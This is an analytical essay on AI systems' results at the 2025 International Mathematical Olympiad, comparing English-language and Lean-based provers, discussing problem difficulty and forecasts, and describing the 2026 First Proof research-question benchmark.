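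GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data may have included the problems or their solutions. Huang and Yang reply that this would also have raised its MathArena score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest and got the same result, so the objection matters little. All three models failed on Problem 6, where Gemini's attempt relied on a false assumption about how the tiles can be placed.

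The best support for the pipeline comes from an independent test. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The contest took place after the code appeared, and its problems were new to the model. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have put it third among 434 human participants, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd.

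These results show that the secret models of Google DeepMind and OpenAI were not the only ones capable of a gold-level set of proofs in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on sale, and two researchers got five solutions from it using well-written instructions and a loop that checked and corrected its answers. A mathematician who typed in a question and read only the first reply would not have seen this ability. Ernest Ryu did the verifier's job by hand that October, checking each reply and sending back the errors.

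### An answer before a proof

ByteDance's and Harmonic's systems also attempted and corrected proofs in a loop, but they used Lean as the verifier. Lean does not miss errors, and it checks proofs quickly enough to use in training. In ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025), the reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not.

Human experts first had to translate the problems into Lean, as they had for AlphaProof the year before. Harmonic emphasizes that people translated nothing else for its system, Aristotle, which wrote the Lean versions of its own intermediate results.

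Most of the 2025 problems required more than translation. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that contestants must prove a given statement in some Olympiad problems, while in others they must find a number or formula and then prove that it is right. The answer alone earns at most 1 point out of 7. In 2025, only the geometry problem required just a proof.

Lean can check a proof only of a definite statement. When a problem says "determine the smallest constant c", a person or a program therefore has to propose a value before a system can try to prove that it is correct. For Problem 3, the statement to prove is that the smallest constant is 4. A system that tries to prove that it is 3 or 5 will never succeed.

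ByteDance and Harmonic both used a language model to guess the answer before proving it. ByteDance's was called Seed1.6-Thinking. Harmonic's had access to simple programming tools, which help because running a program on small cases often reveals the answer. Models that write in English don't need a separate stage for this, since they can guess an answer, test it and start the proof in the same piece of working.

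"Formally verified" therefore covers slightly less than it sounds, because an ordinary language model guessed the answer and a person worded the statement. *Seed-Prover* does not report how many candidate answers each problem had or how ByteDance chose among them.

### Seed-Prover

In earlier provers that wrote a whole Lean proof at once, one failed line made the entire proof fail, and it was hard to tell how much of it was sound. Seed-Prover first writes lemmas, smaller results that lead up to the main one, and then a short proof that combines them. Lean can check each lemma separately, and those that pass are stored so that later attempts can use them, even if they take a different approach.

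ByteDance ran Seed-Prover at three levels of effort. At the lightest, the system writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages, summarizes what went wrong and tries again, up to 8 or 16 times for each attempt. This takes an hour or two. At this level, the corrections let it solve a problem from the 2022 Olympiad within the equivalent of at most 256 complete proofs, instead of the 8,192 it needed without them.

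At the medium level, the system applies the same process to each difficult lemma as well as to the main proof. This was enough to solve Problem 5 in 2025. The resulting proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

At the heaviest level, the system first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that a certain function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has a few thousand proven facts. It then ranks them and uses the best few hundred in a new attempt at the main proof. Facts that the system only rarely managed to prove rank highly, because they often turn out to be crucial. Contestants also look for useful properties before they commit to an approach.

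Problems 1, 3 and 4 all needed the heaviest level. The IMO had officially invited ByteDance and set a submission deadline of 18 July. The proof of Problem 1 missed the deadline, so ByteDance's official result was four problems instead of five.

Seed-Prover also solved 121 of 155 past IMO problems. It was weakest in combinatorics, where it solved 7 of 14, and it solved only 30 of 100 problems in a separate combinatorics collection. Lean itself makes some problems harder. A few of the hardest problems in another test set were multiple-choice questions from an American school contest. They are fairly easy to reason about in English, but they involve counting the roots of an equation, which is awkward to write formally.

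### Aristotle

Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that builds its proofs one step at a time. An unfinished Lean proof has a list of goals, the statements that remain to be proved. A command called a tactic changes the list by proving a goal or replacing it with others. For example, a tactic can split the goal "A and B" into two goals, A and B.

Aristotle uses a language model with more than 200 billion parameters both to suggest tactics for the current goal and to estimate how promising each position is. A search procedure uses these estimates to select where to look next, much as a chess program selects which moves to examine.

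The system needs only one successful tactic to prove a goal, but a tactic succeeds only if the system can prove every new goal it creates. Aristotle therefore picks the most promising tactic and works first on the hardest of the new goals, where a bad tactic will fail soonest. It also tries to disprove each goal so that it can abandon false ones. This is also useful outside contests. Given a few chapters of a textbook that Tao had rewritten in Lean, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as stated and produced counterexamples.

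This kind of search can fail to find a long proof, so Harmonic added a layer that plans in English. A model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs, translates their statements into Lean and corrects them when Lean reports an error. The search then attempts the lemmas. If the main result is still unproved, the model receives a list of the proved lemmas and writes a new set, with either smaller steps or a different strategy. Aristotle ran many copies of this process in parallel. Between failed attempts, Harmonic also retrained the model on the records of its searches to improve it on that particular problem.

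On Problem 4, Aristotle repaired a mistake in one of its informal drafts while turning it into a formal Lean proof. The draft argued that once a certain infinite sequence of positive integers began to fall, it would be "strictly decreasing", and so would eventually become constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence gets smaller at every step, so it can't become constant. The draft had failed to distinguish a sequence that always falls from one that never rises or one that falls at some point. A tired marker might let this pass because the underlying idea was sound, but Lean would reject it.

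Having to prove everything in Lean also affects what kind of proof the system finds. A natural solution to Problem 1 uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a drawing but cumbersome to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle found a more algebraic argument, unlike most of the human proofs Harmonic had seen.

### Separate solvers for geometry

For Problem 2, the geometry problem, each company used a separate program in the style of AlphaGeometry instead of Lean, because Lean has little support for school geometry.

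ByteDance's Seed-Geometry starts from the facts given in the problem and applies rules to them, such as the rule that two triangles with equal angles are similar. Each new fact may allow further rules to apply, and the program continues until it finds no new facts. If the statement to be proved is among the facts, the program has a proof. If not, the diagram probably needs an extra point or line. A language model suggests some, and the program applies the rules again with each suggestion added to the diagram.

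To train that model, ByteDance needed examples of problems that require such additions, and had the program create them. It generated diagrams, derived facts from them and traced each fact back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. Any point that the proof needs but the statement does not mention is an addition that a solver would have to think of. The program produced more than 230 million problems in a little over seven days. After a person entered Problem 2, Seed-Geometry solved it in two seconds.

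Harmonic's program, Yuclid, applies rules in a similar way and also does algebra on lengths and angles. On a standard set of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, it solved 17 and stopped on the other 13 when it could derive no new facts. The whole set took about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core.

### English or Lean

*Aristotle* argues for formal proof because checking a complicated proof in English can be almost as hard as writing one, so a system that produces such proofs faster than people can read them is of limited use. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Wei favors informal reasoning, which he thinks can deal with far more of the world than anyone could formalize. OpenAI wanted methods that would carry over to other tasks. Brown adds that the two approaches are compatible, and that a general model might do even better with a formal system as a tool.

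The Olympiad results did not show which approach was better, since both led to solutions of the same five problems. The formal approach did look easier there than it would be elsewhere, because an expert can translate six short problems about numbers, lines and games without much work. A research question may involve objects that nobody has yet defined in Lean, and people then have to write the definitions before the search can begin.

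The results in English matter more to Kakaes's account, because doubters who tried AI after the Olympiad would mostly have typed their questions into a chatbot. Access to the contest systems came slowly. Harmonic was taking registrations for early access to Aristotle by September 2025. Brown said only that OpenAI wanted mathematicians to have its model and was still working out how to give them access.

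## How hard and how unexpected the result was

According to Quanta Magazine, the result shocked mathematicians because few of them "had expected the programs to get that good that quickly." Whether the five solutions required a new ability is a separate question from whether informed people had expected them. Someone who had not followed AI might be shocked by a score that earlier systems could nearly have earned, and a good forecaster might predict a real advance years ahead.

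### An unusually lopsided paper

In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published three weeks after the contest, Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that the solutions required nothing new. He attributes this to bad luck, because the 2025 exam contained no problem of the right difficulty to reveal a new ability.

Burnham measures difficulty by the MOHS ratings that Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, gives to Olympiad problems. The ratings are one person's opinion, though Burnham considers them about as close to authoritative as anyone can get. The last column describes the proofs from Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models.

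| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

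An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. The 2025 Olympiad had only one hard problem, Problem 6, which Burnham calls "brutal". Since 2000, only one other Olympiad has had five or more problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, and only two other problems have been rated 50. The models' score of five out of six therefore places their ability somewhere in the very wide range between medium and brutal, and their failure on Problem 6 rules out only extremely rapid progress.

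AI systems had also solved harder problems than these five. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. In May 2025, Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO, an American contest with the same format as the IMO and similar difficulty. Even public models were not far behind. In MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5.

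Burnham also read the new proofs, hoping to find something a person would call creative, but found that all five problems could be solved with a fairly obvious approach. He concluded that the result was a small step forward. He thought the models may well have had new abilities but had almost no chance to show them on this exam.

The comparison with AlphaProof is the weakest part of this argument, because AlphaProof's result is little evidence of what a language model could do in English in four and a half hours. AlphaProof worked in Lean for days, on problems that people had translated. It solved its hardest problem through a long case-by-case analysis, repeatedly applying the property given in the question. In his preview of the 2025 contest for Epoch AI, Burnham notes that none of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide looks like AlphaProof's.

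Language models had a much more limited record. According to Burnham's preview, the best public models had solved two of the six USAMO problems, and Deep Think had solved the one rated 30. Solving five of six problems on a new exam was a big increase in the range of problems they could solve, even if no single problem set a record for difficulty.

Burnham replies that the ability was already latent in earlier models. No model did well on the USAMO in March 2025, when students took it, but he wrote at the time that models such as o3-mini had much of what they needed for several problems, including the one Deep Think later solved. He may be right, but almost any improvement looks small next to what an earlier model nearly did, so the same argument would apply to many results that most people would call new.

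### Problem 3: plugging in values

Problem 3 has the highest rating of the five solved problems, so it is the best test of Burnham's claim that the obvious approach was enough. The problem reads as follows.

Call a function f from the positive integers to the positive integers *bonza* if f(a) divides b<sup>a</sup> − f(b)<sup>f(a)</sup> for all positive integers a and b. Determine the smallest real number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

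The goal is to find c, the largest possible ratio of f(n) to n. The function f(n) = n is bonza because the expression then becomes b<sup>a</sup> − b<sup>a</sup> = 0, which every number divides. So c is at least 1. The solution below follows Evan Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025). Each step puts chosen values into the divisibility condition.

1. Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n<sup>n</sup> − f(n)<sup>f(n)</sup>. It also divides f(n)<sup>f(n)</sup>, so it must divide n<sup>n</sup>. Every prime factor of f(n) is therefore a prime factor of n. In particular, if p is prime, f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.

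2. Suppose f(q) is greater than 1 for some prime q. Set a = q and b = n. Since q divides f(q), it also divides n<sup>q</sup> − f(n)<sup>f(q)</sup>. By Fermat's little theorem, x<sup>q</sup> and x leave the same remainder on division by q. Because f(q) is a power of q, f(n)<sup>f(q)</sup> and f(n) also leave the same remainder. So q divides n − f(n). If infinitely many primes q behaved like this, n − f(n) would have infinitely many prime divisors, which is possible only if it is 0. That gives the function f(n) = n again. For every other bonza function, f(q) = 1 for all but finitely many primes q.

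3. From here on, take one of those other functions. Let p be an odd prime, and pick a large prime q for which f(q) = 1 and q − 1 is not a multiple of p. Set a = p and b = q. Then f(p) divides q<sup>p</sup> − 1, which leaves the same remainder as q − 1 on division by p. So p does not divide q<sup>p</sup> − 1, and f(p) cannot be a power of p. It must be 1.

4. Set a = n and let b be an odd prime p. Since f(p) = 1, f(n) divides p<sup>n</sup> − 1, which is not a multiple of p. So p does not divide f(n). This holds for every odd prime, so f(n) is a power of 2.

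5. Set a = n and b = 5. Then f(n) divides 5<sup>n</sup> − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5<sup>n</sup> − 1 is always four times the largest power of 2 that divides n. For n = 2 it is 8, which divides 24, and for n = 4 it is 16, which divides 624. So f(n) is at most 4n.

It remains to find a bonza function that reaches 4n for some n. Let f(n) be 1 when n is odd, 16 when n = 4, and 2 for every other even number. This function is bonza, and f(4) = 16 = 4 × 4, so the answer is c = 4.

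The argument needs some knowledge, including a theorem that guarantees a suitable prime q in step 3. But the condition holds for all a and b, so it is natural to start by trying particular values, and primes are the natural choice because the condition concerns divisibility. Burnham reports that both experimental models took this route with minor variations. OpenAI's model wrote in an odd, telegraphic style, with passages such as "impossible. So cannot. So indeed".

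Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, helped mark this problem at the contest. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), he recalls waking up jet-lagged at 5 a.m. and having a full written solution by 6. He normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within four and a half hours. He realised then that this one was "way easier than the jury expected" and that the medal cut-offs would be high.

The students' marks support Chen's view. More than 15% of the students solved Problem 3, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. Burnham gave that figure on X, in a post reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post about the announcements. Chen adds that Problem 3 was the only one that any public model solved consistently in MathArena's test. His account and Burnham's both contradict Riehl's statement that the best commercial models produced no complete solutions.

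Problem 3 was the highest-rated problem that the models solved, but it was unusually easy for a Problem 3, so it is poor evidence of a new ability. Its easiness does not fully explain their gold-level score, though, because it also raised the students' marks. With a typical Problem 3, the models might have finished on 28 points, equal to four complete solutions, but the gold cut-off would probably have been lower too. In three of the previous ten years, that score was enough for gold.

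### Problem 1: easy for students, awkward for models

Problem 1 has the lowest rating, 5, and it causes Burnham's argument more trouble than Problem 3 does.

A line is *sunny* if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given whole number n of at least 3, n different lines together pass through all the points (a, b) where a and b are positive integers and a + b ≤ n + 1. How many of the lines can be sunny?

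The points form a triangle with n points along each side, and none of the three sides is sunny. The edge of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points. A line that does not run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. But 2n is smaller than 3(n − 1) when n is 4 or more, so at least one line must run along a side.

Removing that line and the points on it leaves a triangle with n − 1 points along each side, covered by n − 1 lines, with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which has only six points and three lines to check. If one of the three lines runs along a side, then either none or one of the other two is sunny. If none of the three does, each line must pass through exactly two points, and the only way to arrange this makes all three sunny. The number of sunny lines can therefore be 0, 1 or 3.

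Chen's solution reduces the problem from n to 3 in one sentence, while the experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step. Burnham suspects that the models lack anything like human spatial intuition and so cannot simply see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. He guesses that extra thinking time let them find the algebraic argument instead.

When Burnham wrote, no public model in MathArena's test had solved Problem 1, the easiest for people. The models did best on the problem that people found hardest of the five. MOHS ratings measure difficulty for human contestants, so a low rating can't show that a solution required nothing new from a machine.

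Burnham's guess about thinking time still looks good. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models that failed in MathArena's test, but Huang and Yang's pipeline got a correct solution to Problem 1 from it without new training, by giving it more computing power and making it check its own work.

### Problem 6: a better tiling than the diagonal

Problem 6 is easy to understand. Matilda has a grid of 2025 × 2025 squares and wants to place rectangular tiles on it, along the grid lines and without overlaps. The tiles can have different sizes. Every row and every column must have exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest number of tiles she needs?

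The obvious idea is to leave the uncovered squares along a diagonal. The remaining squares form two staircases, one above the diagonal and one below. No tile can cover two of the 2,024 squares immediately above the diagonal, because any rectangle that contains two of them also contains a square on the diagonal, which has to stay uncovered. Covering those squares therefore takes 2,024 tiles. The same is true below the diagonal, which makes 4,048 tiles in total.

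That is the fewest tiles possible with the uncovered squares on a diagonal, but Matilda may put them elsewhere. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal requires six tiles, while the following arrangement uses five. Each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square.

```
A  ·  B  B
A  E  E  ·
·  E  E  C
D  D  ·  C
```

Moving the uncovered squares apart makes room for a larger tile in the middle, and the saving grows with the grid. Chen gives the general answer as n + 2√n − 3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 4 this is 5. For Matilda's grid, where n = 2025 and √n = 45, it is 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112, little more than half the obvious guess. The floor of Sunshine Coast Airport, the nearest airport to the exam, has a suitable pattern.

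A contestant who finds the arrangement still has to prove that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles, and the proofs are long. Burnham infers that no language model even found the number 2112, because none earned partial credit.

OpenAI's Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that he doubted he could solve Problem 6 even with months to think and a big hint about the main idea. He thinks models do better on problems that break into many small steps than on those that need a leap of insight, as combinatorics problems often do.

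Burnham would have learned more from a somewhat easier problem of the same kind. The 2024 contest had one, about a snail called Turbo who must cross a grid with 2,022 hidden monsters and remembers where each failed attempt ended. It is of roughly medium difficulty, but Burnham thinks it needs real creativity. AlphaProof failed to solve it, and OpenAI's o4-mini failed all 100 times Burnham gave it the problem. The 2025 contest had nothing like it, so it didn't test whether the new models could solve such a problem.

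### Five proofs without a gap

Burnham still considers the medal-level score somewhat important. Each experimental model could submit only one solution per problem, and none of the five solutions had logical gaps. He sees this as an advance in reliability.

The result matters because plenty of other work is like a proof in ordinary English, in that people can recognise when it is good but could not write a test for it. Burnham takes the five proofs as evidence that a language model can meet such a standard, at least when the reasoning isn't too hard.

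Both systems worked on several approaches in parallel, so a single submission could follow several attempts. But choosing a sound proof from the drafts, without help from a person or Lean, also tests judgement.

This concession supports Quanta's account more than Burnham's title suggests. Mathematicians had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful, so a model that reliably gets medium-difficulty proofs right would be far more useful to them than one that does so only occasionally, even if both can solve the same problems. Five problems are a small sample, but "that good" is a fair description if it refers to dependable proofs in English, though not if it suggests that the models had begun to solve a harder kind of problem.

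### Forecasts that counted any AI system

Most public forecasts asked when any AI would reach gold. A Lean prover such as AlphaProof would have counted.

The best-documented disagreement was between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who competed in the 2008 Olympiad, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. They argued in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn gold under the contest's time limit at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano has since conceded.

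He explained his thinking shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He had first thought gold was well over five years away, and raised his estimate of the chances only after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs. He calls this a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine. The same mistake may help explain why mathematicians were so surprised.

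In 2022, Christiano mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year with a low cut-off. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and that prediction proved more accurate. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests. By his rule, the hardest problems were Problem 3 in 2024 and Problem 6 in 2025, both in combinatorics, and no AI solved either.

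One reply to Christiano's 2022 post closely anticipated what happened. The commenter, a former IMO silver medallist who had since served on the jury of another elite contest, noted that the 2015 paper had five fairly mechanical problems and a hard combinatorics problem as Problem 6. The commenter wrote that a dedicated AI might score 35 points on a paper like that without being remotely able to solve Problem 6.

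Larger groups were no more optimistic than Christiano. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests, but the Olympiad result was the biggest surprise.

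These forecasts were at least three years old by the time of the contest, and expectations had changed a lot since then. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a series of median forecasts for the year AI would win gold. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, then 2028, and 2026 by July 2024, the month Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score. That last forecast was only about a year off.

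Prediction-market odds of an AI gold medal were lower closer to the contest. In the spring, a market on the 2025 contest alone, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, stood at 77%. The separate market on which Christiano commented stood at 45% shortly before the contest. Both markets accepted proofs in Lean or English but applied the students' time limit, so results from Harmonic and ByteDance, whose systems took days, would not have counted.

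The prices reflected more than traders' opinions of AI. In the spring, some people discussing *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* wondered whether the big companies would make a serious attempt, and whether the organisers would choose problems that AI finds difficult. Others doubted that the people settling the bet would judge it fairly. Given these doubts, a price of 45% doesn't necessarily mean that traders thought AI was incapable of winning gold.

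Burnham was more confident, and his preview gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. He expected it to succeed through long, laborious work on problems that needed little creativity, in which case the medal would be little evidence of new abilities. Google announced no AlphaProof score in 2025, so nobody can check the forecast directly. Harmonic's Aristotle, which also writes its proofs in Lean, solved the same five problems as the language models. Burnham had said he cared little about how long such a system took, so his reasoning looks sound even though the company and the method were different.

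For AI in general, Quanta's phrase "few had expected" describes expectations in 2022 much better than those in the weeks before the contest. By then, a gold medal for some kind of AI system in 2025 or 2026 was close to the standard forecast among people who followed the question.

### Forecasts about language models writing in English

Google DeepMind and OpenAI got their scores with language models that wrote their solutions in ordinary English within the students' time limit. Far fewer people had predicted that AI would do it this way than had predicted that it would reach such scores.

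Terence Tao came closest to ruling out the result. In June 2025, about a month before the exams, he described a proposal for an AI Olympiad on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*). AI systems would get the same problems, time limit and judges as the students, so they would have to write in natural language. The host hoped this might happen at the next IMO, but Tao said it would not, because AI's performance was "not good enough in the time period."

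Tao was wrong about the performance, though he was unusually well placed to judge it, having spent much of that spring testing AlphaEvolve with Google DeepMind researchers. He relied mainly on the 2024 result, and thought an approach that needed days for one problem could not scale to longer proofs. For proofs in English, he saw the obstacle as the cost of grading them during training, which OpenAI's new method apparently overcame.

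Burnham's preview also included separate forecasts for language models. He gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, and two solved five. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models both met that condition by solving Problem 3, although he did not have an unusually easy Problem 3 in mind. On X, he wrote that language models had improved at proofs and that he "didn't expect that so soon." This is hard to reconcile with his later view that we learned little from the contest, unless he was surprised by how reliable the models were.

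Even the people who built OpenAI's model had doubts. In 2021, Wei's doctoral adviser asked him to forecast AI's progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of short-answer contest problems much easier than the IMO, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Noam Brown asked him when a model would get IMO gold, and Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025."

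Two months before the contest, researchers at OpenAI still disagreed about whether it would win gold. Brown was ready to bet that it would. Another researcher told him there was really no chance and would have wanted two-to-one odds, which implies a probability below a third. He or she declined the bet because betting against colleagues would be "bad vibes." Sheryl Hsu recalls that the team knew it would have to improve quite a bit. In a post that Willison reproduced, Brown wrote that the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

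Outsiders had good reason to expect the first gold to come from something other than a language model. In the spring of 2025, a trader pointed out that the leading language models had scored below 5% on the USAMO. Another replied that the market wasn't limited to language models, and the first agreed that they "were never the most likely avenue." Deep Think's USAMO result in May suggested this was changing, but it amounted to one medium-difficulty problem.

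Quanta's statement is therefore right about the systems that produced the most famous results, and it holds even if mathematicians were keeping up with AI news. Those who failed to predict a language model's gold in 2025 include Tao, members of the team that achieved it, and a specialist who published forecasts days before the exams.

There is less evidence about how shocked mathematicians in general were. Most participants in forecasting tournaments and betting markets aren't mathematicians, and before July 2025 nobody seems to have polled mathematicians on whether they expected such a result. Chen, writing as vEnhance, was "generally impressed" by how far language models had come since 2024, although he found the medal comparisons more distracting than helpful.

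David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, took the news harder. In a post that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces, he doubts he could answer a single IMO question and calls the result "a gut punch." But he also says it "isn't news, exactly." METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had been tracking the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and White thought AI had become able to solve problems of about an hour and a half when METR's trend predicted it would.

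## Contest problems and research questions

Kakaes cautioned in Quanta Magazine that Olympiad problems are "puzzles with known answers, not open questions." Contest problems also differ from research questions in other ways, at least one of which probably matters more.

### Five differences

Every Olympiad problem has a known solution, so contestants can be sure that a proof exists and that a talented high school student can find it in the time allowed. Researchers don't have this assurance and may spend an hour or a year trying to prove something false.

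Olympiad methods are elementary, while a research question may depend on a definition that only a dozen people use. Contestants have an average of an hour and a half for each problem, but good research usually takes months or years.

Contestants also work on questions that somebody else chose. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *First Proof* that most of the important work in modern research is figuring out what the question is and building a framework for answering it. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. Before Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change.

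Success is easy to recognise at an Olympiad. Markers work from a solution and a marking scheme, and they finish within days. Peer review of a typical research proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

### A lemma that took an afternoon

These differences don't always occur together. Sucharit Sarkar, a mathematician at UCLA, and two colleagues had defined a new kind of space, built from strings of algebraic symbols, and wanted to know whether it was always contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a single point. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes Sarkar's account. In about an hour, the three proved that every loop in the space can shrink to a point. They spent another two or three hours trying to prove the same for every sphere. Then they looked for a counterexample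 and found one immediately, "much to their disappointment".

The problem took about as long to solve as an Olympiad problem, but in other ways it was plainly research. The three mathematicians had invented the definition themselves, nobody knew the answer, and their first guess was wrong. Contractible spaces are also well outside the school curriculum.

Sarkar later submitted the question to First Proof, the challenge that Quanta discusses alongside the Olympiad, and all four AI systems in that round solved it. One of them showed that the space in its counterexample is the surface of a ball, on which every loop can shrink to a point although the surface as a whole cannot. But the systems had an easier job than Sarkar because they received a finished definition and a yes-or-no question that somebody had already answered. Their task was closer to a contest problem than to the research done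 by the people who thought of the lemma.

By Quanta's criterion, nearly all of First Proof's questions are puzzles with known answers, and other people chose them. First Proof goes beyond the Olympiad because the methods are advanced, the relevant papers can be obscure, and the answers are hard to mark.

### What the sceptics argued in July 2025

Daniel Litt argued most carefully against inferring research ability from the medals. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 21 July, Litt called an AI that wins IMO gold "obviously immensely impressive" but denied that it meant mathematics was solved or that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and Lean's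 community certified the computer-checked proof as correct the next day.

Litt listed some likely obstructions to good research by an AI working alone: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. The post doesn't elaborate, but their meaning in mathematics is fairly clear. A model would have to keep track of a very long argument, decide which results to aim for first, and avoid any fatal error over hundreds of pages. Its developers would have to reward good research without a precise definition of it, and train the model for topics on which only a few papers exist. Litt added that some or all of these obstructions might soon be overcome, or might already have been.

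Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, also doubted, in a post, that solving IMO problems would translate into direct progress in research. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Gary Marcus cite the post and support it by observing that many top mathematicians did well in contests in their youth but many did not, and that plenty of top scorers became competent mathematicians and no more. They write that the skills the contest tests are sometimes useful in research but "far from the most important".

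The career evidence is weaker than it looks. A medallist may achieve little in research for reasons such as taste, stamina, a bad choice of topic or a better-paid job, and few of these apply to a program that anyone can run on a thousand lemmas at once. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had also forecast AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was at most a few months too early.

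Litt's position has held up better because it was about what the July evidence could support. Five contest proofs of moderate difficulty did not show that AI was close to resolving the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who concluded from the post that AI research in mathematics was many years away was wrong, but Litt hadn't written that.

### First Proof's first batch

Eleven mathematicians designed First Proof to test whether AI could answer research questions without expert guidance. They included the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and Lauren Williams of Harvard. None of the eleven worked for or advised an AI company during the project. They meant it as a trial run for a proper benchmark, so they named it after the stage of baking in which the whole batch of dough rises before the baker divides it into loaves.

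Ten of the eleven contributed one question each, from fields as far apart as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Each question had come up in its contributor's own work and had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas from larger papers, and many would not have been important enough to publish alone.

Daniel Spielman of Yale posed one of the easier questions to state, which concerns networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Any assignment of numbers to the vertices gives each edge a value, the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. Spielman calls a set S of vertices *ε-light* if, for every assignment, the edges with both ends in S contribute at most a fraction ε of the total over all edges. He asked whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network has an ε-light set containing at least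 a fraction cε of its vertices. In a large network where an edge joins every pair of vertices, an ε-light set can contain only about a fraction ε of them, so a guarantee for all networks could not be much larger than the one Spielman asked about.

A clever student can understand this question, but nothing in it indicates which theory will help. When the organisers tried it on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, it replied that it could not answer, and instead proved that c can be at most ½. Google's Gemini claimed a full proof, but its argument was vague exactly where it needed to be precise.

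To prevent leaks, the organisers chose questions whose answers had never appeared online, in talks or in any public forum. They first tried roughly 20 candidates on public models, with data sharing turned off, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer. They then encrypted their solutions, posted the questions on 5 February 2026 and gave everyone about a week to work on them. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that Google still kept the test chats for three days and OpenAI for 30, so these precautions were good but not perfect.

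The older literature was a bigger problem than the chats. Hairer had put a short sketch of the answer to the first question on a personal homepage, and ChatGPT found it and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. In the organisers' own tests, the public models got only the ninth and tenth questions right, and closely related work had already been published for both. The ninth extended a theorem that its contributor had published in 2024. ChatGPT's answer to the tenth was better than that of Tamara Kolda, who had set the question, but she then found its main idea in an existing paper that the model had not cited.

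### Who solved what, and with how much help

| Entrant | Questions apparently solved | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, tested by the organisers | 2 | None after the first prompt |
| Outside groups combining public models | 1 more | Varied |
| OpenAI's internal model | 5 | Suggested strategies, requested clarifications, chose the best attempts |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed | None, according to Google |

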